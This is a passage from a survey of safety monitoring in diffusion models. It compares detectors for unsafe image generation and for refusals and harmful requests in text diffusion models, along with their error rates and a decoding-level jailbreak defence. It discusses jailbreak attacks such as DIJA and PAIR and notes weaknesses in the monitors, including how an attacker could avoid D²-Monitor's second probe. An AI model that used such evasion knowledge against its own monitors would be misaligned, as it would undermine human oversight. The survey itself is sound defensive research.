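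From these four numbers, a simple classifier predicted whether the other 19 runs on the same question would disagree with one another. Its AUROC was 0.854, meaning that, given one question where the other runs disagreed and one where they agreed, it ranked the pair correctly about 85 percent of the time. Using only the model and the benchmark gave 0.753. Slow commitment is a sign that a rerun might end differently, so it can help estimate whether an answer is settled without rerunning the question. This estimate can't serve as an early warning, because one of the four measurements is taken when the run is 90 percent complete.

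In 84 percent of cases, all 20 runs gave the same answer, so the prompt had largely settled the answer from the start for most of these questions. The results for LaViDa also suggest this. On GSM8K, how quickly the model committed to an answer had no clear relationship with how often its runs agreed.

Early commitment and consistent answers were associated with higher accuracy, but in 78 cases the model committed early, nearly always gave the same answer, and was wrong. The paper's figures imply that about 19 percent of the early, consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 36 percent of all answers. A monitor that treated early, consistent answers as correct would miss these errors, and generating more answers wouldn't reveal them.

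Li, Zhou and colleagues found that wrong GSM8K answers usually kept changing until the last 20 percent of the steps, which they describe as a natural safety mechanism for Prophet. This pattern doesn't seem to hold generally. In LaViDa, Kim and Choi found that wrong answers became stable almost as early as right ones. On M³CoT, 97.1 percent of the explanation was still unwritten when wrong answers became stable, compared with 98.5 percent for right ones. Decoding in blocks may also partly explain the GSM8K result, because it can delay the final answer whether it is right or wrong.

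### Decoders that can revise committed words

All the timing and reset results above come from decoders that never change a word once they have written it. Newer decoders can revise what they have written, and *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) distinguishes methods that overwrite a visible token with another from those that turn it back into a mask, as ReMDM does.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced *LLaDA2.1*, a large model that can replace a token it has already written in the current block of text if it now ranks a different one higher. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of this method in *Beyond Replacement*. If a draft is missing a word, every later word is one place too far to the left, and the decoder would have to replace them all. The researchers trained a version of LLaDA2.1 that can also insert and delete tokens.

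As a stress test, the model wrote a whole block at once and then repaired it by editing. Its average score over twelve benchmarks was 27.5 when it could only replace tokens and 47.2 when it could also insert and delete them. When the decoder wrote only the tokens it was fairly confident about, the scores were 54.9 and 57.1, respectively. Better editing therefore recovers much of the quality lost by writing the block at once, but the remaining gap shows that early choices still affect the result.

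An editor's training also limits what it can fix. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) reports that LLaDA2.1 learned to correct random words, but its own mistakes are fluent and confident. The model sometimes got the last digit of an answer wrong after correct reasoning, and sometimes corrected itself too much before giving a short factual answer. Training it on its own errors reduced both problems.

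It is an open question whether such a decoder would use late evidence better than the models Liao and Li tested. It could in principle rewrite the old rationale without a reset. But it changes a word when the surrounding text makes another word more likely, and in a coherent but mistaken rationale, the surrounding text supports the mistake. The partial resets failed, which suggests that changing a few words at a time might not be enough.

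DiffusionGemma can replace any word in its current block, and it sometimes changes its answer. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked it how many square numbers are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after. At step 3, its predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the most likely two-digit number. At step 4, its most likely answer was 9, which is right only if 400 counts. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8.

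Engels and colleagues also saw runs in which a wrong answer stayed in place after the reasoning was filled in. This was common when changing the answer would have shifted all the following words, a problem that insertion and deletion are meant to solve. They suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has converged.

The length of a response behaves more like the layout of an image. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma predicted after one step that every position beyond 55 would be empty, and the finished response had 50 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate after one step stayed close to the final length. Much of this accuracy could come from the prompt, which states how many sentences to write.

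Revision also makes individual words less reliable as evidence. In another test, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" had to replace any final digit 3. In successful runs, DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor would miss the 3 if it read only the finished text, and would report a digit that the answer doesn't contain if it read only the early steps.

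## Monitoring image generation at early steps

Companies that run image generators usually check for unsafe content in the prompt and in the finished image. A prompt filter misses unsafe images that come from harmless-looking prompts. An image filter can catch those, but only after generation is finished. The image's layout can be read from the model's state starting at the first denoising step, so a monitor that checks this state during generation might catch an unsafe image sooner. The monitor's designers have to decide what it reads, at which step, and what happens after it flags an image.

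### What a monitor can read

The simplest signal is the predicted noise, which the network outputs at every step anyway. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, IGD, on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. The training data were 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts for violent, sexual and otherwise inappropriate images, and 1,400 harmless captions of ordinary photographs. IGD correctly classified 91 percent of new prompts of the same two kinds. When set to catch 95 percent of the unsafe prompts, it also flagged 26 percent of the harmless ones.

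A monitor can also read the network's internal activations. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes a monitor, Wukong, that does this at step 10. It reuses a layer of the U-Net that matches words to regions of the image. Wukong gives this layer seven category words, such as "violence", and a small trained network turns the matches into seven probabilities. With SDXL, this takes about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than ten for finishing the image and checking it. However, Wukong depends on the U-Net's structure, and the paper leaves transformers, which most recent generators use, to future work.

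Two other monitors turn the model's state into something closer to a picture. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) converts the noisy state into a rough 128-by-128 image with a linear formula that can be fitted on as few as 100 examples. It then blurs out the fine noise and passes the result to an image classifier. Because every generator's state becomes an image, one classifier can serve many generators. At step 20 of 50, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that are right, was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training. On four new generators, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, and the classifier missed about a third of the unsafe images from two of them, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

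*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the predicted clean image instead of the noisy state, using the latent grid directly without decoding it. About halfway through generation, its F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a classifier applied to finished images. This accuracy requires a separate detector for each generator and a large set of generated training examples. For Qwen-Image-2512, one example takes about 25 seconds to generate, so the largest training set, with 50,000 examples, would take about 350 hours on one GPU.

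### When to read, and what to do after a flag

Later readings are usually more accurate but leave fewer steps to skip if the run is stopped. Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten. IGD's accuracy instead fell from 91 percent at step 5 to 81 percent at step 15, then climbed back to 90 percent at step 50. With about 1,300 test prompts, this drop is too large to be sampling error in the test set, so the best step for one signal may be a poor choice for another. Step numbers don't transfer between generators either. The InGuard detector runs after four of nine steps in one model and after nine of twenty in another.

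IGD, Wukong and FlowGuard stop generation when they flag an image. Steering the image towards something safe is harder, because it has to happen before the unsafe content is fixed. In an example from Liu, Zhang and Long, Stable Diffusion received a prompt for a bloody bathroom scene during the first step only, then a prompt for a dog on grass, and the finished image still contained blood. This is only one example, but it fits the evidence that colour is fixed early.

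*NDM* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the early predicted noise and responds with a negative prompt of adjustable strength. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, score the predicted clean image every five steps, and a second network sets how strongly to suppress the unsafe part of the next noise prediction. With unsafe prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, this cut the share of inappropriate images from 41 to 21 percent. A service that steers generation therefore also needs to check the final image. Results got sharply worse when Han and Lee scored the image every six steps instead of every five.

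Before denoising starts, InGuard uses a classifier to grade the model's text encoder's representation of the prompt. It blocks the worst prompts, edits the representation of risky ones and leaves the rest alone. The halfway detector then checks for unsafe images that got through. Editing made between 30 and 68 percent of the unsafe images safe, depending on the generator.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared the whole InGuard system with an ordinary prompt filter and image filter used together. With both systems, about 98 percent of requests ended safely, but InGuard blocked or visibly altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 9.3 to 10.6 percent for the ordinary filters. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the halfway detector, and the two systems used different thresholds for blocking prompts.

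### How CSTI works

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, used the difference between the two passes of classifier-free guidance, with and without the prompt, to build a monitor called CSTI. It takes readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and makes one decision after step 15:

1. At one layer in the middle of the network, subtract the activations without the prompt from those with it.
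2. For each channel, calculate the average of this difference over the whole image, and its root mean square, which measures its size regardless of sign.
3. Join the results from the three steps into one list. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,280 channels, the list has 7,680 numbers.
4. Compress the list to 128 numbers and apply a linear classifier to get a risk score.

Li, Wu and colleagues fitted the classifier on 144 examples of an unsafe concept and 256 benign examples. None of them were adversarially written prompts. Each generator needs separate classifiers for nudity and violence, but fitting each one takes only 400 short runs.

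To turn the score into a decision, CSTI compares it with the scores of 200 other benign prompts:

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high) / 201

The monitor flags a request if p is at most 0.075, which means that no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored at least as high as the request. If future harmless requests resemble those 200, this rule will wrongly flag at most 7.5 percent of them on average. Since p only reflects how the request's score ranks against the scores of the harmless prompts, a p of 0.02 doesn't mean the request has a 2 percent chance of being harmless.

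### Detection rates and false alarms

For the main comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of 300 further benign prompts. They then measured the share of unsafe prompts each monitor caught in six collections for nudity and two for violence. Several of these collections contain adversarially written prompts. The averages below weight nudity and violence equally.

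| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% |

CSTI's advantage is largest on the last two models, both transformers. Its weakest result was 78 percent, on one collection of adversarial prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The 5 percent false alarm rate is imprecise, because 15 false alarms among 300 prompts are compatible with a true rate of 3 to 8 percent.

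Most of the signal is already present at step 5. A classifier using only that step caught 88.4 percent of the nudity prompts and 85.2 percent of the violence prompts. The average was 92.2 percent with step 15 alone and 94.5 percent with all three steps.

Combining steps made more difference to false alarms. With thresholds set on the 200 benign prompts, the three-step version wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of the benign test prompts, compared with 15.9 percent for step 5 alone, 13.5 percent for step 10 and 10.4 percent for step 15. All three single-step versions exceeded the 7.5 percent limit, and step 5 was at about twice the limit. Chance could explain an excess of a few points, but probably not the eight points at step 5. More likely, the benign test prompts differed from the ones used to set the thresholds. A company's users will write prompts that differ from both sets, so it would have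 to set the threshold again on its own traffic.

Li, Wu and colleagues also tested the monitors on OVERT, a set of harmless prompts that are harder to classify than ordinary benign ones because they closely resemble unsafe prompts. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of 1,600 such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. IGD flagged about 16 percent on both, and Wukong flagged 20 and 18 percent. However, the researchers had first adapted all three monitors using 200 prompts from the same set, and the rates could be much higher without such examples. The researchers also don't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted monitors still caught.

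### Reading the prompt or reading the image

A monitor can reach a high detection rate by detecting only what the user asked for (a prompt signal), so a high rate doesn't show that it detects anything about the image in progress (a generation signal). A prompt signal is the same for every image made from a given prompt, while a generation signal differs between those images.

The monitors' labels already favour one or the other:

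| Monitor | What it reads | When | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | The prompt |
| Wukong | U-Net activations | Step 10 of 50 | The finished image |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture of the noisy state | Step 20 of 50 | The finished image |
| InGuard (halfway detector) | Predicted clean image | About halfway | The finished image |
| CSTI | Activations with the prompt minus those without | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | The prompt |

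Li, Wu and colleagues say that CSTI should stop risky inputs whether or not they would have produced an unsafe image. There can be far more risky inputs than unsafe images. When Liu, Zhang and Long generated images from I2P prompts, only 32 percent were unsafe. IGD's developers counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, so a monitor that flagged nearly all of them would have scored well under their labels and badly under Liu, Zhang and Long's.

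Similarly, many of the prompts that CSTI correctly flagged by its own standard would probably have produced images that a pornography filter would pass. Wang, Li and colleagues used Z-Image-Turbo to generate images from prompts in three of the collections used in CSTI's nudity tests. An AI judge found pornographic content in 50 percent of the images from one adversarially written collection, 11 percent from another and 16 percent from I2P. In its tests on Z-Image, CSTI flagged 99, 93 and 96 percent of the prompts in those collections. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of the model and nudity is a broader category than pornography.

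CSTI's design also makes it likely to pick up a signal from the prompt. At the first step, the state is random noise unrelated to the prompt, so any difference between the two passes comes from adding the prompt. By step 5 the state has changed, but averaging over the whole image discards most of the information about where things are, leaving mainly a summary of how the prompt affects the network.

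Fitting the same kind of linear classifier to the text encoder's output for the same 400 examples could show whether denoising improves detection. If this classifier did as well as CSTI, unsafe prompts could be detected without running 15 denoising steps first. Li, Wu and colleagues compared CSTI with three prompt filters, which caught between 25 and 43 percent of the unsafe prompts on average. But they used those filters ready-made, so CSTI's advantage may come from how it was fitted. InGuard's prompt classifier, which uses the text encoder's output, correctly classified the severity of sexual content for 93 to 94 percent of prompts, though these resembled its training data.

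A prompt signal is enough for a company that wants to refuse certain requests. It is less useful for catching unsafe images that a harmless prompt produces by accident, because the monitor's output would be the same for every image from that prompt.

Wukong provides stronger evidence of a signal from the generation itself, beyond the prompt, because its labels can differ between images from the same prompt. Its dataset has 7,640 prompts with ten images each. Of the images, 54 percent are unsafe, and 90 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, so at least 40 percent of the prompts must have produced both safe and unsafe images.

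But Liu, Zhang and Long report a single AUROC of 0.955 for images from all prompts, and a detector can score higher on this measure by recognising risky prompts. Suppose half the test images come from ordinary captions that never produce unsafe images, and half come from risky prompts that produce them 60 percent of the time. A detector that only identified which prompts were risky would reach an AUROC of 0.86 without using any information about the individual images.

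### One prompt, many seeds

An experimenter can separate the two signals by holding the prompt fixed and starting each run from a different random seed, so that only the starting noise varies. The prompt "Two people in bed, oil painting" might sometimes give a sleeping couple and sometimes a sexual scene. A monitor that reads only the prompt can't predict which runs will produce the sexual scene, although it may score very well on an ordinary benchmark.

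The experiment would go as follows:

1. Generate 100 images from each of many ambiguous prompts, and keep about 20 prompts for which between 30 and 70 percent of the images are unsafe.
2. Let every run finish, and save the monitor's score at each step under study.
3. Have people label the finished images without seeing the prompts or scores, and set aside images on which they disagree.
4. For each prompt separately, calculate how often an unsafe image had a higher score than a safe one. This is the AUROC within that prompt.
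5. Average the results over the prompts, none of which the monitor has seen in training.

With only a prompt signal, the average within-prompt AUROC would be about 0.5 at every step. If it were 0.5 at step 5 and 0.8 at step 15, a reading at step 5 couldn't replace one at step 15. For a prompt with 50 safe and 50 unsafe images, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.06. Averaging over 20 such prompts reduces it to about 0.013, so 2,000 images are enough to detect even a weak generation signal.

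A result of 0.5 wouldn't prove that the information is missing, because under a deterministic sampler it is always there in some form. A different monitor might find it. Guo and colleagues' probes could pick out the better-looking images from a single prompt, so early activations differ between seeds in ways a probe can use.

Anyone with the Wukong dataset could try a rough version without making new labels. If its test split resembles the rest, it contains about 300 prompts with both outcomes, and Liu, Zhang and Long recorded the seed for every image. The labels would need checking first, because an AI model assigned them. In one published example, two images from the same prompt both show hands, but the labelling model described one as artistic and the other as possibly sexual. Pairs like this measure label consistency more than what the generator did.

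### Why most flags are false alarms

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common unsafe requests are, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-positive rates. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests to a service are unsafe. A monitor with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false positives would flag 95 of the unsafe requests and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away nearly 5,000 harmless requests to stop 95 unsafe ones.

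It would be better to treat a flag as a reason for a second check. Suppose flagged runs continue to the end, and a stronger classifier then examines the finished images. Suppose this classifier catches 95 percent of unsafe images and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. For simplicity, assume that every unsafe request leads to an unsafe image.

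| Policy | Unsafe requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests refused | Finished images examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse on the early flag | 95 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Examine only flagged images | 90 | 50 | 5,090 |
| Examine every image | 95 | 999 | 100,000 |

The second policy misses five more unsafe images than the third but refuses only a twentieth as many harmless requests. In practice, the monitor's and the classifier's mistakes won't be fully independent. Both could wrongly flag a picture of a surgical operation, for example, so the second policy would refuse more than 50 harmless requests.

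Stopping at step 15 cuts the time for a single image by 61 to 72 percent in Li, Wu and colleagues' tests. But by the same arithmetic, a service that stops only the flagged runs saves between 3 and 4 percent of its total computation, nearly all of it by refusing harmless requests. Stopping the 95 unsafe runs saves less than 0.1 percent of the total. The second policy, letting flagged runs finish, gives up these savings and mainly reduces the number of images to examine. That could matter a great deal if the second check uses a large vision model or a person.

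Refusing immediately makes sense only at a much stricter threshold. For half of the flags to be right at 95 percent detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. CSTI's rule can't be set that low with 200 benign prompts, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. It would need at least 999 benign prompts.

A stricter threshold also catches fewer unsafe requests. If the scores of harmless and unsafe requests followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that detected 95 percent of unsafe requests at a 5 percent false positive rate would detect only about 58 percent at a 0.1 percent rate. A service could use both thresholds, stopping the run at once if the score is above the stricter one and examining the finished image if the score falls between the two.

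## Monitoring refusals and harmful requests in text diffusion

A safety monitor for a chatbot can detect either harmful requests or the model's failures to refuse them. A model trained for safety refuses most harmful requests, so the second group is much smaller. When Wang, Shi and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B-Instruct the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, only 4 of its answers were unsafe. A perfect detector of harmful requests would have flagged all 313, including the 309 that the model answered safely. Harmful requests can be detected from the prompt alone, but predicting a failed refusal requires some sign of what the model is about to do.

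### When refusal words appear

Wang and colleagues traced refusals through generation in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B. They used StrongREJECT, the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and versions of both rewritten with DIJA, an attack designed for text diffusion models. Between 85 and 97 percent of LLaDA's safe answers, depending on the prompt set, followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", so they used "sorry" and "can't" as markers of refusal. The network's top prediction was one of these words most often during the first 8 percent of steps, at positions in the first 2 to 8 percent of the answer.

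An autoregressive model generates the opening words of an answer first, so early in time and early in the text mean the same thing. In masked diffusion they can differ. To separate them, the researchers wrote a short refusal sentence into the masked answer before generation began and varied its position. The effect was largest in the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, which have had no training in refusing requests:

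| Position of the refusal sentence in the answer | Unsafe answers, LLaDA base | Unsafe answers, Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 86% | 66% |
| At the start | 8% | 11% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 17% | 25% |
| 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 75% | 42% | 60% |

A refusal that is present from the first step makes LLaDA's answers safer wherever it is placed in the answer, but it works best at the start. In Dream, a refusal three quarters of the way through the answer makes little difference. Part of the effect may come from how the answers were rated, because Llama Guard 3, the language model that rated them, read the inserted sentence along with the rest. In one published example of a safe answer, the base model first goes along with the request and starts refusing only at the inserted sentence.

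Words that signal agreement, by contrast, make a safety-trained model more likely to give an unsafe answer if they are in place early.

A second experiment tested how late in decoding a single refusal word can still make an answer safer. The researchers used 100 prompts mixed from the four sets and chose one step, from the 1st to the 64th, at which to intervene. If "sorry" or "can't" was the model's best guess at any masked position at that step, the decoder committed it there. Otherwise the run continued unchanged. In the base models, committing the word in the first few steps made answers safer, but the benefit was mostly gone after step 8. In the safety-trained models, the benefit disappeared around steps 16 to 32.

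The effect may fade because a late "sorry" has less influence once more of the answer is in place. It may also fade because the late interventions happened less often, since the decoder could commit the word only where it was already the best guess, and this becomes less common as the run goes on. Counting only the runs in which the decoder committed a word would show which explanation is right.

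In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline using a different measure. They filled in harmful answers to 150 requests one token at a time and compared the predictions of safety-trained LLaDA models with those of the base model. The predictions differed strongly in the earliest steps and soon became much more alike, whether the tokens were filled in from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. This shows that safety training has little influence once harmful text is in place. The test is less informative about when an ordinary refusal forms, because its answers were harmful from the start.

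### Refusal signals that don't last

To study why some refusals fail, Wang and colleagues made a longer list of refusal words for each model. A word qualified if safety training had raised its probability in the early steps on harmful requests and it was much less probable on coding tasks. They counted a refusal signal whenever a listed word was the model's best guess at any of the first 16 positions, at any step. They also measured persistence, the longest run of steps before commitment in which the listed words' combined probability stayed above a low threshold (about 0.6 percent for LLaDA and 0.2 percent for Dream).

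| Model and outcome | Refusal signal appeared | Decoder committed it | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Wang and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers usually occur because refusal signals are too weak or too brief, and seldom because they are absent. The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. LLaDA's ten leading refusal words include "but", "information" and "provide", and Dream's include "really" and "important". Such words are common in helpful prose but rare in computer code, so comparing them with coding tasks would not have removed them. Measuring how often the signal appears in answers to harmless questions would show how much of the 98 percent is related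 to refusing. A monitor can't use the signal's presence alone to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because the signal appears in nearly every answer to a harmful request.

The commitment rates separate the outcomes almost perfectly, but the comparison is close to circular. Nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers contain a stock refusal, so the decoder must have committed refusal words at some point while generating them.

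Persistence is more promising, since it is measured before commitment and differs between outcomes by a factor of about three or four. But the published averages don't give the error rate of a monitor that used persistence to predict the outcome. They may also rest on few cases, since at the rates the paper reports, LLaDA gave only about 40 unsafe answers across the four prompt sets. Most of those answers were to rewritten prompts, so persistence might partly reflect which prompt the model received. A monitor also can't distinguish a signal that will last 7 steps from one that will last 21 until at least the eighth step, and by then committing a refusal word has lost much of its effect.

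### Committing the refusal early

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a decoding method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which requires no training. It works only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions of the answer:

1. At each position that is still masked, add up the probabilities of all the listed refusal words.
2. Check that the total is above the persistence threshold, and that it is at least 0.001 higher than the total for a short list of words typical of compliant answers.
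3. Check that at least one refusal word is among the ten most likely words there.
4. If a position passes these checks three steps in a row, commit the most likely refusal word at that position.

The method can do this at most twice per answer. Because its threshold is low, it can commit a word that the network assigns a probability of less than 1 percent.

| Test | LLaDA, ordinary → RAEC | Dream, ordinary → RAEC |
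|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, unsafe answers | 1.3% → 1.6% | 1.9% → 0% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.6% → 6.7% | 3.8% → 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8% → 6% | 5% → 3% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% → 23.3% | 10.0% → 5.3% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.5% → 34.0% | 26.5% → 12.8% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 54.7% → 54.4% | 29.3% → 29.1% |
| AG News, accuracy | 82.3% → 82.2% | 87.8% → 87.3% |

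On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, RAEC roughly halved Dream's unsafe answers, with or without the attack, and reduced LLaDA's by about a fifth. Against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request repeatedly until it works, LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers fell from 48 to 36 percent. Two people also rated LLaDA's answers on JailbreakBench with DIJA. The share rated unsafe fell from 14 to 7 percent for one rater and from 12 to 8 percent for the other, so the gain doesn't come from a quirk of the automatic judge.

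Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so a fall from 8 to 6 percent is two answers. In one test, the researchers restricted RAEC to the first two steps. By the published procedure, this should switch it off, because no position can pass the checks three times in two steps. Yet the rate of unsafe answers was 5 percent, compared with 8 percent for ordinary decoding. Unless the code differs from the description, a gap of three points on this set can arise by chance. Removing the persistence requirement raised the rate from 6 to 7 percent, a difference of one answer, so these tests can't show that persistence matters.

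The tests of usefulness also don't measure the most likely drawback, which is refusing harmless requests. The math problems in GSM8K and the news stories in AG News don't look much like harmful requests, so a decoder could refuse many innocent questions about medicines or locks without losing any accuracy on either benchmark. Testing for this would require harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

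It is also unclear how well the method would work against a stronger version of the attack. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) also tested LLaDA on the same JailbreakBench requests, using an attack of the same name, and 78 percent of its answers were unsafe. Wang and colleagues found 8 percent, or 12 to 14 percent when human raters judged the answers. Differences in judging therefore don't explain the gap, and the two groups must have carried out the attack or the decoding differently.

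### D²-Monitor: counting hesitation

Refusal words are a narrow marker. A model can decline without any of them, or apologize and then comply. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the network's activations instead in D²-Monitor, which classifies requests as harmful or harmless in five stages:

1. At every denoising step, average one layer's activations over the whole sequence.
2. Apply a linear probe, which gives a score. The sign of the score is the verdict, and its size is the distance from the probe's decision boundary.
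3. Count the steps at which that distance is below a margin τ. These are hesitation steps.
4. If the count is no higher than a limit λ, let the steps decide by majority vote.
5. Otherwise, pass the activations from the first hesitation step to the last to a larger probe, which makes the decision.

Suppose τ is 1, λ is 4 and positive scores mean harmful. A run whose score stays near 3 has no hesitation steps, and the monitor flags it by majority vote. If the score stays between −0.5 and 0.8 for ten steps, the larger probe classifies the run. Liu and colleagues set τ so that about half of the examples had at least one hesitation step, and trained the larger probe only on those examples.

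The idea depends on the linear probe being wrong more often on runs with hesitation. Accuracy here is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests. The linear probe scored 10 to 14 points lower on runs with any hesitation than on steady runs. The gap was wider when runs were grouped by their number of hesitation steps. With τ set so that 30 percent of runs had any hesitation, the probe scored about 30 points lower on the runs with the most hesitation steps than on steady runs.

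Some gap is inevitable, because any probe makes more mistakes near its own boundary. But the count also predicted those mistakes better than the network's uncertainty about its words did. It tended to pick out adversarial prompts, too. In WildGuardMix, a dataset of natural and adversarially written prompts, about 47 percent of the test prompts were adversarial, compared with 64 to 88 percent of those that D²-Monitor passed to the larger probe.

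Liu and colleagues tested four versions of LLaDA on WildGuardMix (1,700 test prompts) and ToxicChat (about 5,000 prompts from real users). The table gives the F1 scores of a linear probe that reads only the last step, a linear probe that reads the average over all steps, and the better of two versions of D²-Monitor.

| Model | WildGuardMix: last step | All steps | D²-Monitor | ToxicChat: last step | All steps | D²-Monitor |
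|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 88.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 90.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 90.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 87.4 |

Reading the whole run improved the linear probe's score in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by one or two points. The kind of probe can matter much more than which steps it reads. On ToxicChat with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a small nonlinear probe that read only the last step scored 86.9, compared with 76.0 for the linear probe and 90.3 for D²-Monitor.

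Liu and colleagues compared the last step with the whole run, but not with the first step or the first quarter, which is the important comparison for early monitoring. The majority vote also needs every step, so the monitor produces a result only when the answer is finished. A version that stopped as soon as the count passed λ might produce one earlier, but nobody has tested this.

A larger limitation is that the labels describe the prompt, so flagging a harmful request counts as correct even if the model refuses it. Detecting harmful prompts may not require the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to classify the text of the prompts. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, about the same as D²-Monitor on the 8-billion-parameter models. D²-Monitor's advantages are that it has less than a thousandth as many parameters and uses activations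 the model computes anyway.

The text classifier also did better on unfamiliar prompts. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on a third dataset, OpenAI-Moderation. The better version of D²-Monitor on LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 75.3 and 70.5, even though the researchers adjusted its two thresholds on examples from each new dataset.

Even on familiar data, D²-Monitor's error rates are high for a monitor that acts alone. On WildGuardMix with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it caught about 85 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of harmless ones. On a service where harmful requests are rare, most of its flags would therefore be false alarms. Liu and colleagues also note that an attacker could avoid the larger probe by keeping the number of hesitation steps low.

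### Monitors that act before the answer is finished

A few systems do act early. Jeung and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream to produce a warning signal. They masked some of the words in harmful and safe answers, then trained the models to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position in the harmful answers and to restore the original words in the safe ones. After this training, a high probability of the end-of-text token means that the model treats the request or the text so far as harmful.

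Their early monitor reads this probability once, at the leftmost masked position in the first step. Reading it at later positions would cause false alarms on short harmless answers, which also end early. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor made refusals on 520 harmful requests six times faster. It also wrongly refused 1.6 percent of requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but modestly increased wrongful ones.

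A text diffusion model can stop before it has written anything, but in masked diffusion, a monitor at that point can detect only a signal from the prompt. The answer is all masks at the first step, so the network's input is the same in every run from a given prompt. Image models and DiffusionGemma don't have this limit, because they start from random states that differ between runs.

The end-of-text probability can also rise later in a run. Jeung and colleagues show an answer to a disguised request that starts to comply and then fills up with end-of-text tokens. This is closer to monitoring the model's behaviour, but they give only examples and don't measure how many failures a mid-run threshold would catch or how many harmless answers it would cut short.

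The training worked well as a defence. The success rate of DIJA on LLaDA fell from 83 to 1.3 percent, and the average over five kinds of attack fell from 60 to 7 percent. The effect on harmless requests was mixed. On 70 long harmless prompts that look harmful, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 56 to 47 percent, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 46 to 54 percent.

Lee and colleagues added a detector without changing the model's weights. The detector is a linear classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads the average activations at the committed positions. It runs once, after the first block of 32 tokens in a 128-token answer. If it flags the block, the system masks the block again, along with 80 percent of the prompt, and regenerates the masked tokens while pushing the activations towards a refusal.

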